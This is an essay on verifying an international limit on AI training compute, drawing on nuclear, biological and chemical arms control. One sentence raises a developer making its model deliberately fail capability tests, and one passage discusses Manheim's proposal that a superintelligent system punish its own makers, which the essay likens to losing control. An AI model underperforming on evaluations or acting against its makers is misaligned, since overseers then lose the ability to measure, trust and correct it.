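At sixfold a year, cutting the threshold tenfold makes up for about 15 months of progress. A lower threshold also covers more companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a 10²⁵ threshold could burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors. He put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ calculations a few days before Anthropic published its much lower figure.

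Some readers took Anthropic's disclosure as bad news for any treaty that relies on counting compute. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) wondered whether small unmonitored sites had already become dangerous. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so its strongest might well have needed more than 10²⁶ operations. This is a fair reading, and it means that a threshold could still cover the most dangerous models, though only for a short time if progress continues at the same rate.

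An agreement could slow the decline in the number of calculations needed by restricting research as well as chips. The sixfold estimate describes a period when thousands of well-funded researchers were competing to improve their methods. Scher informally guesses that a legal ban would cut work on the most advanced AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If efficiency then only doubled each year, the same result would still take 2.5 × 10²⁵ calculations after two years, or 72 days with 10,000 chips. Some new methods also improve efficiency only in large training runs, so a small secret project would gain less from them than the average.

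Governments could also lower the threshold every year. To keep up with a sixfold annual gain, they would have to reduce it from 10²⁶ calculations to below 3 × 10²⁴ in two years. Published proposals for outright bans already range from 10²⁷ down to 10²⁴, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A lower limit would cover more of the capable models but would be harder to enforce, because a thousand chips can perform 10²⁴ calculations in 29 days and satellites can't reliably find a site that small.

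AI companies have begun to discuss measures that follow capability more closely. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that each company set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which is a model's error at predicting text after the first stage of training. Better training methods lower the loss even if the number of calculations stays the same, so a limit on loss would not go out of date in the way a limit on calculations does. But pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns in later training, such as how to write code or solve scientific problems. Other parties would also need access to the model to check its loss, whereas they can estimate the size of a data centre from outside.

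### Better monitoring also exposes more secrets

Daley considers a fairly modest agreement, under which the United States and China would each declare every training run above a threshold and let the other monitor it. To check a declaration, monitors might want to know how many chips a site has, how it connects them, how busy they are and how much data moves between them. The same facts would show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings it uses for military work.

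This is the trade-off between assurance and exposure that Coe and Vaynman found in older arms agreements. Daley adds that AI itself makes it harder to manage. Software that can detect a forbidden training run from power and network data can also detect other activity. Monthly totals might show how often a laboratory runs big experiments. Combined with satellite pictures, job advertisements and shipping records, they might even show when its next model is due. A government also has to consider what its rival could learn from the stored data in ten years, with better software.

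Daley expects this to produce a loop. A government that fears exposure hands over less data, so its rival becomes less sure that the government is complying and asks for more access. Better analysis could restore some certainty, but it also gives the first government more reason to hold data back. Domestic opponents of the agreement can point to any remaining doubt and demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying again. A stronger monitoring system could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

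It could also make one easier, since better analysis might provide the same assurance from less data. Which effect is larger depends on whether the parties can limit what they hand over. Two governments will have the problem Daley describes if they share raw power readings from every data centre, and much less of it if they exchange only a yes or no.

Daley calls the property they need filterability. Inspectors would learn whether the country was complying separately from everything else, and the country could check what they had collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore anything they were not supposed to see would not be enough. The small trusted computer that reruns work and reports only mismatches is one way to get closer to this. Another is zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement, such as "this run stayed below the limit", without revealing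 anything else about the run. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse say these proofs still take so much computing that they suit only narrow tasks.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if monitors can keep asking questions. Suppose monitors may ask whether a training run exceeded any size they choose. Each answer can halve the range of possible sizes, so ten answers can narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. To limit these leaks, the parties would have to agree in advance on the questions as well as the form of the answers. Daley says recent work has reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that the methods would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. The methods also could not stop intelligence agencies from combining the answers with other information.

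Governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. During the debate over a nuclear test ban, scientists found that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a very large underground cavity. Opponents of the ban took this as proof that verification would fail, while supporters stressed how hard it would be in practice. Daley expects similar arguments about every imaginable way around a compute threshold. Some will expose real faults, and others will be excuses to reject the treaty.

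Daley suggests testing the equipment jointly before negotiations begin, with published margins of error and agreed assumptions about what a cheater could do. Seismologists from different countries spent two decades on similar work for the comprehensive test ban. For AI, he wants laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists to run short, repeated trials, which could start in each country separately or without official backing.

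## Would an AI violation be found in time, and what could others do?

If inspectors find a secret training run, what the state behind it loses depends on how other governments respond. The strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US arms control agency, argued in his January 1961 article "After Detection—What?" that even a government that expects inspectors to catch it may cheat if it thinks it can discourage, evade or absorb the response. North Korea, for example, built a bomb even after inspectors had caught it cheating.

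In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Iklé considered four possible consequences for a cheater: hostile world opinion, a political reaction by the injured country, military measures to restore the position that country would have held without the agreement, and measures that go further. He expected little from most of them, according to Roberts's *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (2001). Hostile world opinion would soon fade. Sanctions would worry cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and the injured country might drop them if they interfered with policies it cared about more.

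Restoring the military position has a different weakness, because the violator ends up no worse off than if nobody had signed. Iklé summed up the violator's reasoning as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the formula for cheating, the loss if caught, *L*, is then close to zero. With *G* at 20 and *c* at 1, the break-even detection probability *p*\* is 95 per cent, compared with 63 per cent when *L* is 10. A violator of AI limits that already owns its chips may also have a *c* of almost zero, which pushes *p*\* towards 100 per cent. Even excellent inspectors could not deter it, unless it valued the agreement enough to mind losing it.

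Iklé therefore wanted the injured countries to go beyond restoration by treating cheating as a sign of aggressive intent and building up their forces until the violator was worse off than before. He accepted that this would be expensive for them too and would lead to a more dangerous arms race.

### How long would a violator need?

A response also has to come before the violator finishes. For uranium, inspectors can estimate how long that leaves. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Breakout time is roughly

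separative work still needed / work the plant can do in a year.

Inspectors know the first figure from weighing the uranium and the second from the number and type of centrifuges. The table applies the standard enrichment formula to a plant with a capacity of 5,000 units a year producing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at 90 per cent enrichment, about enough for one bomb. The exact figures depend on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste.

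| Starting material | Work needed | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7% uranium-235) | about 5,400 units | 13 months |
| Low-enriched uranium (5%) | about 1,200 units | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium (60%) | about 90 units | 1 week |

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early, because more than 99 per cent of natural uranium is the wrong isotope for a bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran relied on this fact. It limited Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium, which lengthened the estimated breakout time, the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. The estimate doesn't include the time needed to build the bomb, and it would be wrong if Iran had a secret enrichment plant.

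Nobody can do the same calculation for AI. An outsider who knows how many chips a state has can work out when a training run of a given size would finish, but not what the resulting model could do. AI also has no equivalent of the 25-kilogram threshold, because nobody knows how capable a system must be to give its owner a decisive advantage. Better training methods keep changing how much capability a chip can produce, while a centrifuge's output stays about the same from year to year.

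*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that AI developers have not been able to forecast how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. Further training and extra tools can then make a finished model considerably more capable, in ways its developers did not foresee. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure as they improve.

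Inspectors are much less likely to catch a short project than a long one. If they have a 10 per cent chance of discovering a project each month, as in the earlier nuclear example, cutting its length from twelve months to three lowers their overall chance of catching it from 72 to 27 per cent. If governments also need three months to respond, inspectors cannot catch the shorter project in time.

### How much faster has AI research become?

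For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. The team concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Its calculation from an index of benchmark scores gave 1.9, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors.

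METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This makes inspection harder, because if a project speeds up without needing more chips, inspectors have no new buildings or power lines to notice.

The next table shows how such a speed-up would affect a secret project that would have taken a year at the old pace. Monitors again have a 10 per cent chance of finding the project each month.

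| Speed-up | Length of project | Chance of discovery | Chance of discovery with three months to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 72% | 61% |
| 1.3 times | 9.2 months | 62% | 48% |
| 2 times | 6 months | 47% | 27% |
| 3 times | 4 months | 34% | 10% |

In the earlier example, a state that expected only a temporary lead had a *p*\* of 50 per cent. To deter it from a twelve-month project, monitors would need a 7 per cent chance of discovering it in each of the first nine months. For a six-month project, they would need a 21 per cent chance in each of the first three months.

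A secret project might not speed up as much as Anthropic did, since it would probably have fewer chips for experiments. METR's figure may also overstate progress on messier work, because METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers. But some tasks a cheater would want a model to do, such as breaking into computers, have very clear answers.

OpenAI's figures describe individual tasks, not the overall pace of research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the company's AI agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI warned that the increase may partly reflect changes in the tasks its researchers gave the agents. Success rates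 also varied widely by type of task. The agents' rate was 79 per cent at watching training runs for problems and 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models.

Thomas Kwa of METR argues that producing eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research progress, because research also depends on other work and on compute. If coding takes up half of a project's time and becomes instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as before.

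Forecasts go well beyond these measurements. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz draws on METR's report and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher but expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments. At the time of METR's study, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

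Even if negotiators reject the forecasts, the speed-up already measured is enough to turn a comfortable margin into a thin one. An agreement that left today's models in use would also let a cheater use them to help with its research.

### Racing, sanctions and chip cut-offs

The victims of cheating could quickly resume their own AI development, because they would still have chips and researchers, but this would not by itself remove the cheater's lead. If the cheater had worked in secret for six months and everyone then advanced at the same speed, it would stay six months ahead. The result would resemble Schelling's rearmament race, with one side starting well ahead.

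Resuming development might also frighten the governments that kept to the agreement more than the one that cheated. A government that had signed because it feared losing control of AI would be threatening to bring that danger back, and the cheater might reasonably doubt that it would carry out the threat.

Sanctions would be safer but slower. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, thought sanctions played an important part in bringing its leaders to a deal. For AI, the obvious sanction is to stop selling chips to the cheater. Few factories make advanced chips, so governments could do this quickly if the countries that host those factories agreed. But the cheater would keep the chips it had. If a quarter of them failed each year, it would still have about 87 per cent after six months, which might be long enough to finish. The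 United States has also restricted sales of its most advanced chips to China since 2022, so it has less left to threaten China with.

Governments would also have to agree that a violation had happened. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins known as "yellow rain" in Afghanistan and South-East Asia. Many governments friendly to the United States were unconvinced, and Roberts thinks the episode damaged American credibility for years. An accusation about AI might rest on electricity readings and an informer's word, which would be easy to dispute.

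States that accept the evidence may still prefer to do nothing. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the NPT showed little interest in North Korea's violation, and East Asian members showed little in Iraq's. A large lead in AI might alarm more countries than either of those violations did. But the UN Security Council could not punish the most likely suspects, the United States and China, because both can veto its decisions.

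### What attacks on nuclear sites achieved

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it had begun to operate. Iraq never rebuilt it and so lost its most obvious route to plutonium. But Saddam Hussein's government then put far more people and money into the secret uranium enrichment programme that inspectors missed throughout the 1980s. Historians still disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or made the government more determined to get one.

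Ten years later, a much larger bombing campaign also failed to end Iraq's nuclear program. American planners knew of only a few of Iraq's nuclear sites when the Gulf War began, and inspectors later found about twenty. The bombing did real damage, but dismantling the rest of the program took Iraq's defeat on the battlefield and years of inspection.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites, and Israel killed several of its nuclear scientists. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the attacks had set Iran's nuclear program back by a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. The attacks reduced Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, but they also caused inspectors to lose track of the uranium it had already enriched.

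These cases suggest that force can delay a programme when the attacker knows where the important buildings are. But none of the targets could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, and decided against it. Attacking an American or Chinese data centre now would mean attacking a nuclear power.

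### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang nevertheless think rivals would attack a dangerous AI project. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They argue that a state has two reasons to fear a rival's bid for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every intellectual task. The rival could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. In their view, no major power would accept either risk, so each should expect the others to wreck its project before it succeeds, and therefore should not start one.

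Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses to an AI project. Spies would first find out what the project was doing. Hackers or insiders could then quietly corrupt its training data, damage the model or make chips fail more often. If that failed, the attacker could openly disable cooling systems or power plants, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

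Hendrycks and colleagues do not think a state could shield a big project from attack or sabotage. Above-ground data centres have no defence against hypersonic missiles, while underground ones would take three to five times as long to build and could push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Spies and saboteurs could also act during construction. To keep the stand-off from becoming a war, they want governments to explain the escalation ladder in advance, build data centres far from cities and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

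Deterrence by sabotage resembles nuclear deterrence less than the name suggests. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* notes that retaliation is not the core of the scheme. A nuclear power can strike back after an enemy attacks, but a saboteur has to act before its rival finishes. That requires an estimate of the rival's breakout time, which nobody can make for AI.

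A state that threatens sabotage also needs to know what it is forbidding. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line, and expects such research to take months and be visible to rivals. *Refining MAIM* replies that the research might move too fast for anyone to respond, and that a state could approach the line in steps, none of which would seem worth a fight. The threat of sabotage is supposed to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but without inspections they cannot tell when to carry out the threat. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, adds that a victim might struggle to identify who had sabotaged it.

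Sabotage may also fail to stop the project. Developers track a model closely during training and save versions along the way, so they can go back to the last good one. A project spread across many sites, companies and types of chip would be hard to damage all at once. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that broke Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to *Refining MAIM*. In the war games its author had seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other repeatedly, and both kept going, but more slowly. To stop a determined rival, a state might have to threaten much broader attacks, with a much greater risk of war.

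Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone had a theory of it, so the useful task is to make those threats less dangerous. They seem right about how governments might behave, but their argument does not show that the threats would work.

An AI capability agreement would remove some of these difficulties. It could set a much earlier limit, such as one on the number of chips in one place, and its inspectors would provide evidence that spies might not. *Refining MAIM* itself recommends earlier limits that rivals can monitor. Delay alone would also be more useful. If a secret project had one month left and other governments needed three months to agree on a response, sabotage that set the project back by four months would give them enough time, though the risk of escalation would remain.

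### Punishment agreed in advance

States could commit to a penalty before anyone cheats, which would make it harder for the injured country to back down. But a penalty deters only if someone can impose it on the violator, and a state with a decisive lead in AI might be too powerful for anyone to punish.

To get round this, Manheim (2026) proposes, in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, broad public agreement that anyone who breaks a commitment on AI should lose more than they gained. The superintelligent system that the cheater had built would enforce this. If people endorsed the principle widely enough, the system would almost certainly learn of it from its training data. If it also shared ordinary human values, it would recognise the treachery and could refuse to reward its makers, or punish them. If it did not share those values, building it would be even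 more foolish.

The punishment is attractive because it would fall on a cheater that nobody else had caught. Suppose successful cheating is worth 100, but with probability *r* the system leaves its makers 100 worse off than if they had complied. An undetected project is then worth 100 − 200*r*. If *r* is 10 per cent, it is worth 80, and *p*\* falls only from 91 to 89 per cent (with *c* at zero and *L* at 10). If *r* is 50 per cent, cheating gains nothing even without inspectors.

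A government would probably put *r* much closer to the first figure. It would try to build a system that obeyed it, and would see the system's loyalty as proof of success, while Manheim sees it as a warning. An AI system that punished its own makers would also alarm many people, since that is close to what they mean by losing control. The proposal does nothing about a cheater that wants only a modest lead from a less capable system. Manheim says the proposal would not ensure safety and that states and companies would still have to agree on the rules, but he thinks it could shift incentives at least slightly.

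### Can others undo a violation?

Suppose inspectors find the secret data centre and the state gives in. If it were an enrichment plant, the inspectors could remove the uranium and dismantle the centrifuges, and the state would need years to replace them.

A trained model is a small file. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a thumb-sized drive. A state could hand over the original and swear that it had deleted every copy, and inspectors could not confirm this.

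Seizing the model or destroying its data centre also would not erase the work it had already done. By the time inspectors arrived, the model might have found flaws in foreign computer networks, designed a weapon or discovered a better way to train models. Its owner could also have used its answers to train a smaller model that was easier to hide.

But a file does nothing without chips to run it. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise that a state's power would depend on how many chips it had as well as on how capable its systems were. Running a model takes roughly two calculations per parameter for each fragment of text. A chip that manages 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second could therefore produce about 500 fragments a second from the 100-billion-parameter model. Suppose that each copy of the model produces 50 fragments a second while it works:

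| Chips left to the cheater | Copies it could run at once |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 million |

Removing chips would therefore do most to prevent uses that require running the model on a huge scale, such as automating a large part of an economy or running an army of drones. It would do much less to prevent hacking or research. A thousand chips could run 10,000 copies of the model, the number Hendrycks and colleagues use to illustrate fully automated AI research, and satellites cannot reliably find a site that small. A model ten times as large would need 10,000 chips for the same number of copies, which would be considerably harder to hide.

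Because models are easy to copy, the other parties could also demand a copy of the cheater's model, a remedy that has no good nuclear equivalent. If they had enough chips to run it, this would remove much of the cheater's lead within days. But every party would then have a forbidden system. That would be reasonable if they mainly feared that one country would dominate the rest, but it would make very little sense if they had banned such systems because nobody could control them.

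## Is nuclear arms control the right comparison for AI?

People who build or govern AI often compare it with nuclear technology. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA, and Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an AI equivalent of the agency that regulates American nuclear plants (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Several nuclear specialists think the comparison misleads policymakers. Some of their objections concern institutions or domestic law, but others would change the argument about cheating if they are correct.

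### Forty-three attempts to learn from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for work in English, then followed up the reference lists. Each work had to be mainly about the risks or governance of AI, draw explicitly on the nuclear domain, engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations.

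These rules probably bias the sample, because a scholar who thinks there is nothing to learn from nuclear history has little reason to study a nuclear case closely.

Hatz sorted the works by the problem they address:

| Problem | Nuclear material | One lesson that authors draw |
|---|---|---|
| The early years of a transformative technology | The discovery of fission, the Manhattan Project, the Baruch Plan | Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, so a leading AI project should not count on secrecy to keep rivals far behind |
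| International security and strategy | Arms races, deterrence, the NPT | Rivals will reject a plan that locks in one country's lead |
| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA, the INF Treaty, START | Permitted and forbidden AI systems should be easy to tell apart |
| Safety regulation within a country | Nuclear power regulators, liability law | Developers should have to show that their risks are below a set level |

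Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ greatly. Nuclear theory has concepts for describing rivalry, and past failures such as the Baruch Plan are warnings. Ambitious proposals from the 1940s also make it easier to discuss ambitious proposals now. Hatz adds that we can learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

Counting every mismatch as a success makes the comparison almost impossible to refute. A stricter test is whether nuclear history leads people to conclusions they would have missed by studying AI alone. Coe and Vaynman's work passes this test because it explains why a country that intends to comply may still refuse inspection. Much of the looser talk about an "IAEA for AI" does not obviously pass.

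### A technology with uses everywhere

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) emphasise that AI is more widely useful than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, and the most important geopolitical use of nuclear fission is the bomb. AI has uses across the economy, most of them unrelated to weapons.

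They also argue that no ingredient of AI can be controlled the way plutonium or enriched uranium can. They describe the non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Smugglers have already taken advanced Nvidia chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better methods reduce the need for chips.

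This is a strong objection to a plan for keeping AI away from countries that lack it, but a weaker one to a limit that the leading AI powers accept for themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union could each have built thousands more medium-range missiles, and neither controlled the other's supplies. The INF Treaty depended on each being able to see what the other was doing. A similar AI agreement would need to keep AI from countries outside it mainly if one of them could overtake the members.

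Horowitz and Kahn's third argument bears directly on how much a country gains by cheating. A country's first nuclear weapon changes its position at once, even if the weapon is crude. The value of AI rises gradually with performance, so a slightly better model is worth only slightly more. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might be different if it gave its creator a lasting advantage, but they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven.

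If they are right, a small violation of an AI agreement would resemble a few extra warheads under a high cap, with *G* close to zero. But gradual gains could also let a state exceed the limit in steps that are each too small to be worth a crisis, and end up far ahead.

### What would a treaty count?

A treaty has to define what it forbids. In a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda points out that physics mostly determines how much uranium or plutonium is significant, but compute has no such natural threshold.

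Testing the models directly would also be difficult. The same publication reports a February 2026 roundtable of more than 60 specialists, where several people described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and surprisingly poor at others. Suppose a treaty banned any model that averaged more than 70 out of 100 across four equally weighted tests. A model that scored 100 on hacking and 50 on each of the other three would average 62.5 and be legal, even though it might be the most dangerous model in the world. Negotiators could give hacking more weight, but they would then have to agree on how dangerous it is compared with the other skills tested. A developer could also make its model fail the tests on purpose.

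Counting training compute avoids these arguments but misses some improvements. Daley notes that reasoning models, which do more calculation before they answer, can gain new abilities without a new training run. He therefore treats a compute threshold as a workable warning sign and expects governments will have to keep changing what they monitor. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, goes further and calls it a category error to apply arms control's "count-and-cap" logic to AI. It sees AI competition as a contest between industrial bases over inputs.

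Nuclear negotiators had a milder version of this problem, and arms control continued despite some very rough counting. SALT I counted missile launchers, and both sides then fitted several warheads to each missile, so the number of warheads rose steeply while launchers stayed within the limits. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles.

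Everyone at the SALT talks knew what a warhead was, and knew that a missile with more warheads could destroy more targets, but they lacked a good way to count warheads. Negotiators of an AI agreement would also lack a definition of what to count, so two honest governments could disagree about whether anyone had broken the agreement.

### Does restraint need equal rivals?

The strategic objection concerns parity, or rough equality between the parties. Daley observes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. The leader in an AI race has less reason to stop if winning might bring a lasting monopoly. One study in Hatz's review contrasts the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance, with the NPT, which became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop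 the bomb from spreading.

The historical conditions for verified arms control may have been even narrower. An analysis from Uppsala University (2026) finds that states concluded no new agreements with verified compliance in the 2000s, and argues that such agreements need mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability. This seems to overstate the need for trust. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating over medium-range missiles in 1981, during one of the most hostile periods of the Cold War, and accepted intrusive inspections in 1987 partly because they did not trust each other.

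The two sides of the AI race already disagree about whom a limit would favour, and so do American commentators. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. The National Institute for Public Policy worries that China would use a slowdown to catch up. Both fears could be reasonable, because a freeze at current levels would preserve the American lead, while a somewhat higher cap would let China catch up.

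Inequality matters to cheating because it makes compliance less attractive. The formula has so far given compliance a value of zero. Suppose instead that the country in second place regards staying there for good as a loss of *D*. The break-even probability is then

*p*\* = (*G* − *c* + *D*) / (*G* + *L*).

If *G* and *L* are 10 and *c* is zero, *p*\* is 50 per cent for a country that does not mind being second. If *D* is 5, *p*\* rises to 75 per cent. If *D* is 10, the country loses as much by complying as by getting caught, so no amount of inspection can deter it.

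Some unequal agreements have lasted anyway. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and Japan gave notice in 1934 and left two years later. The NPT has divided its members into two classes for more than fifty years. Parity seems to help an agreement last, but history does not show that it is essential.

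Nuclear rivalry is becoming less of a contest between two powers. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) casts doubt on whether the treaties of the superpower era could work among three nuclear "peers". If each had 1,000 warheads, each would face 2,000 from the other two. The AI race has two clear leaders, so in this respect it resembles the Cold War more than today's nuclear rivalry does.

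### Borrowing the method

Daley accepts the objection about parity but still defends the comparison, which he calls "methodological, not strategic". Arms control scholars have developed ways to ask what inspectors need to see, what else they would learn by looking, and how much doubt a government can accept. Those questions apply to AI even if a lead in AI is nothing like a nuclear arsenal. He adds that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

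Panda and McKeon similarly think verification is one of the areas where the nuclear comparison helps, although Panda is one of its best-known critics. They also warn against planning only for the worst case, a temptation governments find harder to resist as a technology's possible consequences grow.

This defence is convincing, and it also allows for other precedents, since nuclear weapons are not the only technology to have been inspected. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from five international security agreements. Daley uses work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military form from its civilian one, and how deeply the technology is embedded in ordinary industry. Missile silos are distinctive and separate from civilian life, whereas biotechnology's military and civilian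 forms are hard to tell apart and it is deeply embedded in industry, which the Soviet Union fully exploited.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins, except in types and quantities that suit peaceful purposes such as making vaccines. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

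The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and broke it from the start. In the early 1970s its government secretly set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. Its institutes did some civilian work, but they mainly developed weapons for the military. Their scientists bred plague and anthrax that resisted antibiotics, and worked on smallpox. Ken Alibek, who had run a Biopreparat plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, later said it could make 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year once Moscow gave the order. Biopreparat and the military's own laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people.

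In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation but could not prove it, and some respected American scientists found the meat story plausible. In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

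Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in October 1989. Britain and the United States confronted Mikhail Gorbachev's government in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts kept them out of some rooms and gave implausible explanations for others. Alibek left for the United States in 1992 and supplied a much fuller account. Russia agreed that year to further visits, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years, and outsiders never got into the main military laboratories.

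The convention gave neither side a way to check on the other. Alibek wrote that he had believed the Americans were hiding a programme too, until he toured their former sites in December 1991 and found nothing. So at least some of the people who ran the Soviet programme saw it as insurance against American cheating, as the stag hunt would predict.

The case raises doubts about deterring cheating by keeping *G* low. The Soviet Union spent heavily on biological weapons even though it already had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, and an outside analyst might have thought that biological weapons would add very little. With *p* close to zero, cheating is worthwhile whenever *G* exceeds *c*, and Soviet leaders evidently saw more value in these weapons than outsiders would have guessed.

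The Biopreparat case also undermines the earlier, illustrative estimates of how quickly secrets leak. At 0.1 per cent per person per year, a secret known to only 300 people would have a 99 per cent chance of leaking within 15 years. Far more than 300 people must have understood what Biopreparat was for, yet it took about 15 years for a senior insider to reach the West. Soviet scientists could rarely travel, and the penalty for treason was death. Rewards for whistleblowers might therefore expose a secret AI project in California much sooner than one in a closed Chinese or Russian laboratory.

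In the 1990s, negotiators tried to add inspections to the convention. According to Daley, they failed partly because of disputes over commercial secrets, export controls and defensive research on germs, and the nature of the technology made those disputes harder to settle. An AI agreement would run into at least the disputes over commercial secrets.

### The chemical weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who visit commercial chemical plants as well as military sites. Under their supervision, members destroyed about 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, the last of them in the United States in 2023.

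Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb it. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed or destroyed. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) kept finding gaps in the declaration, and in April 2017 a Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, killing more than 80 people. The government also used chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that no country could be expected to give up. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been part of the programme.

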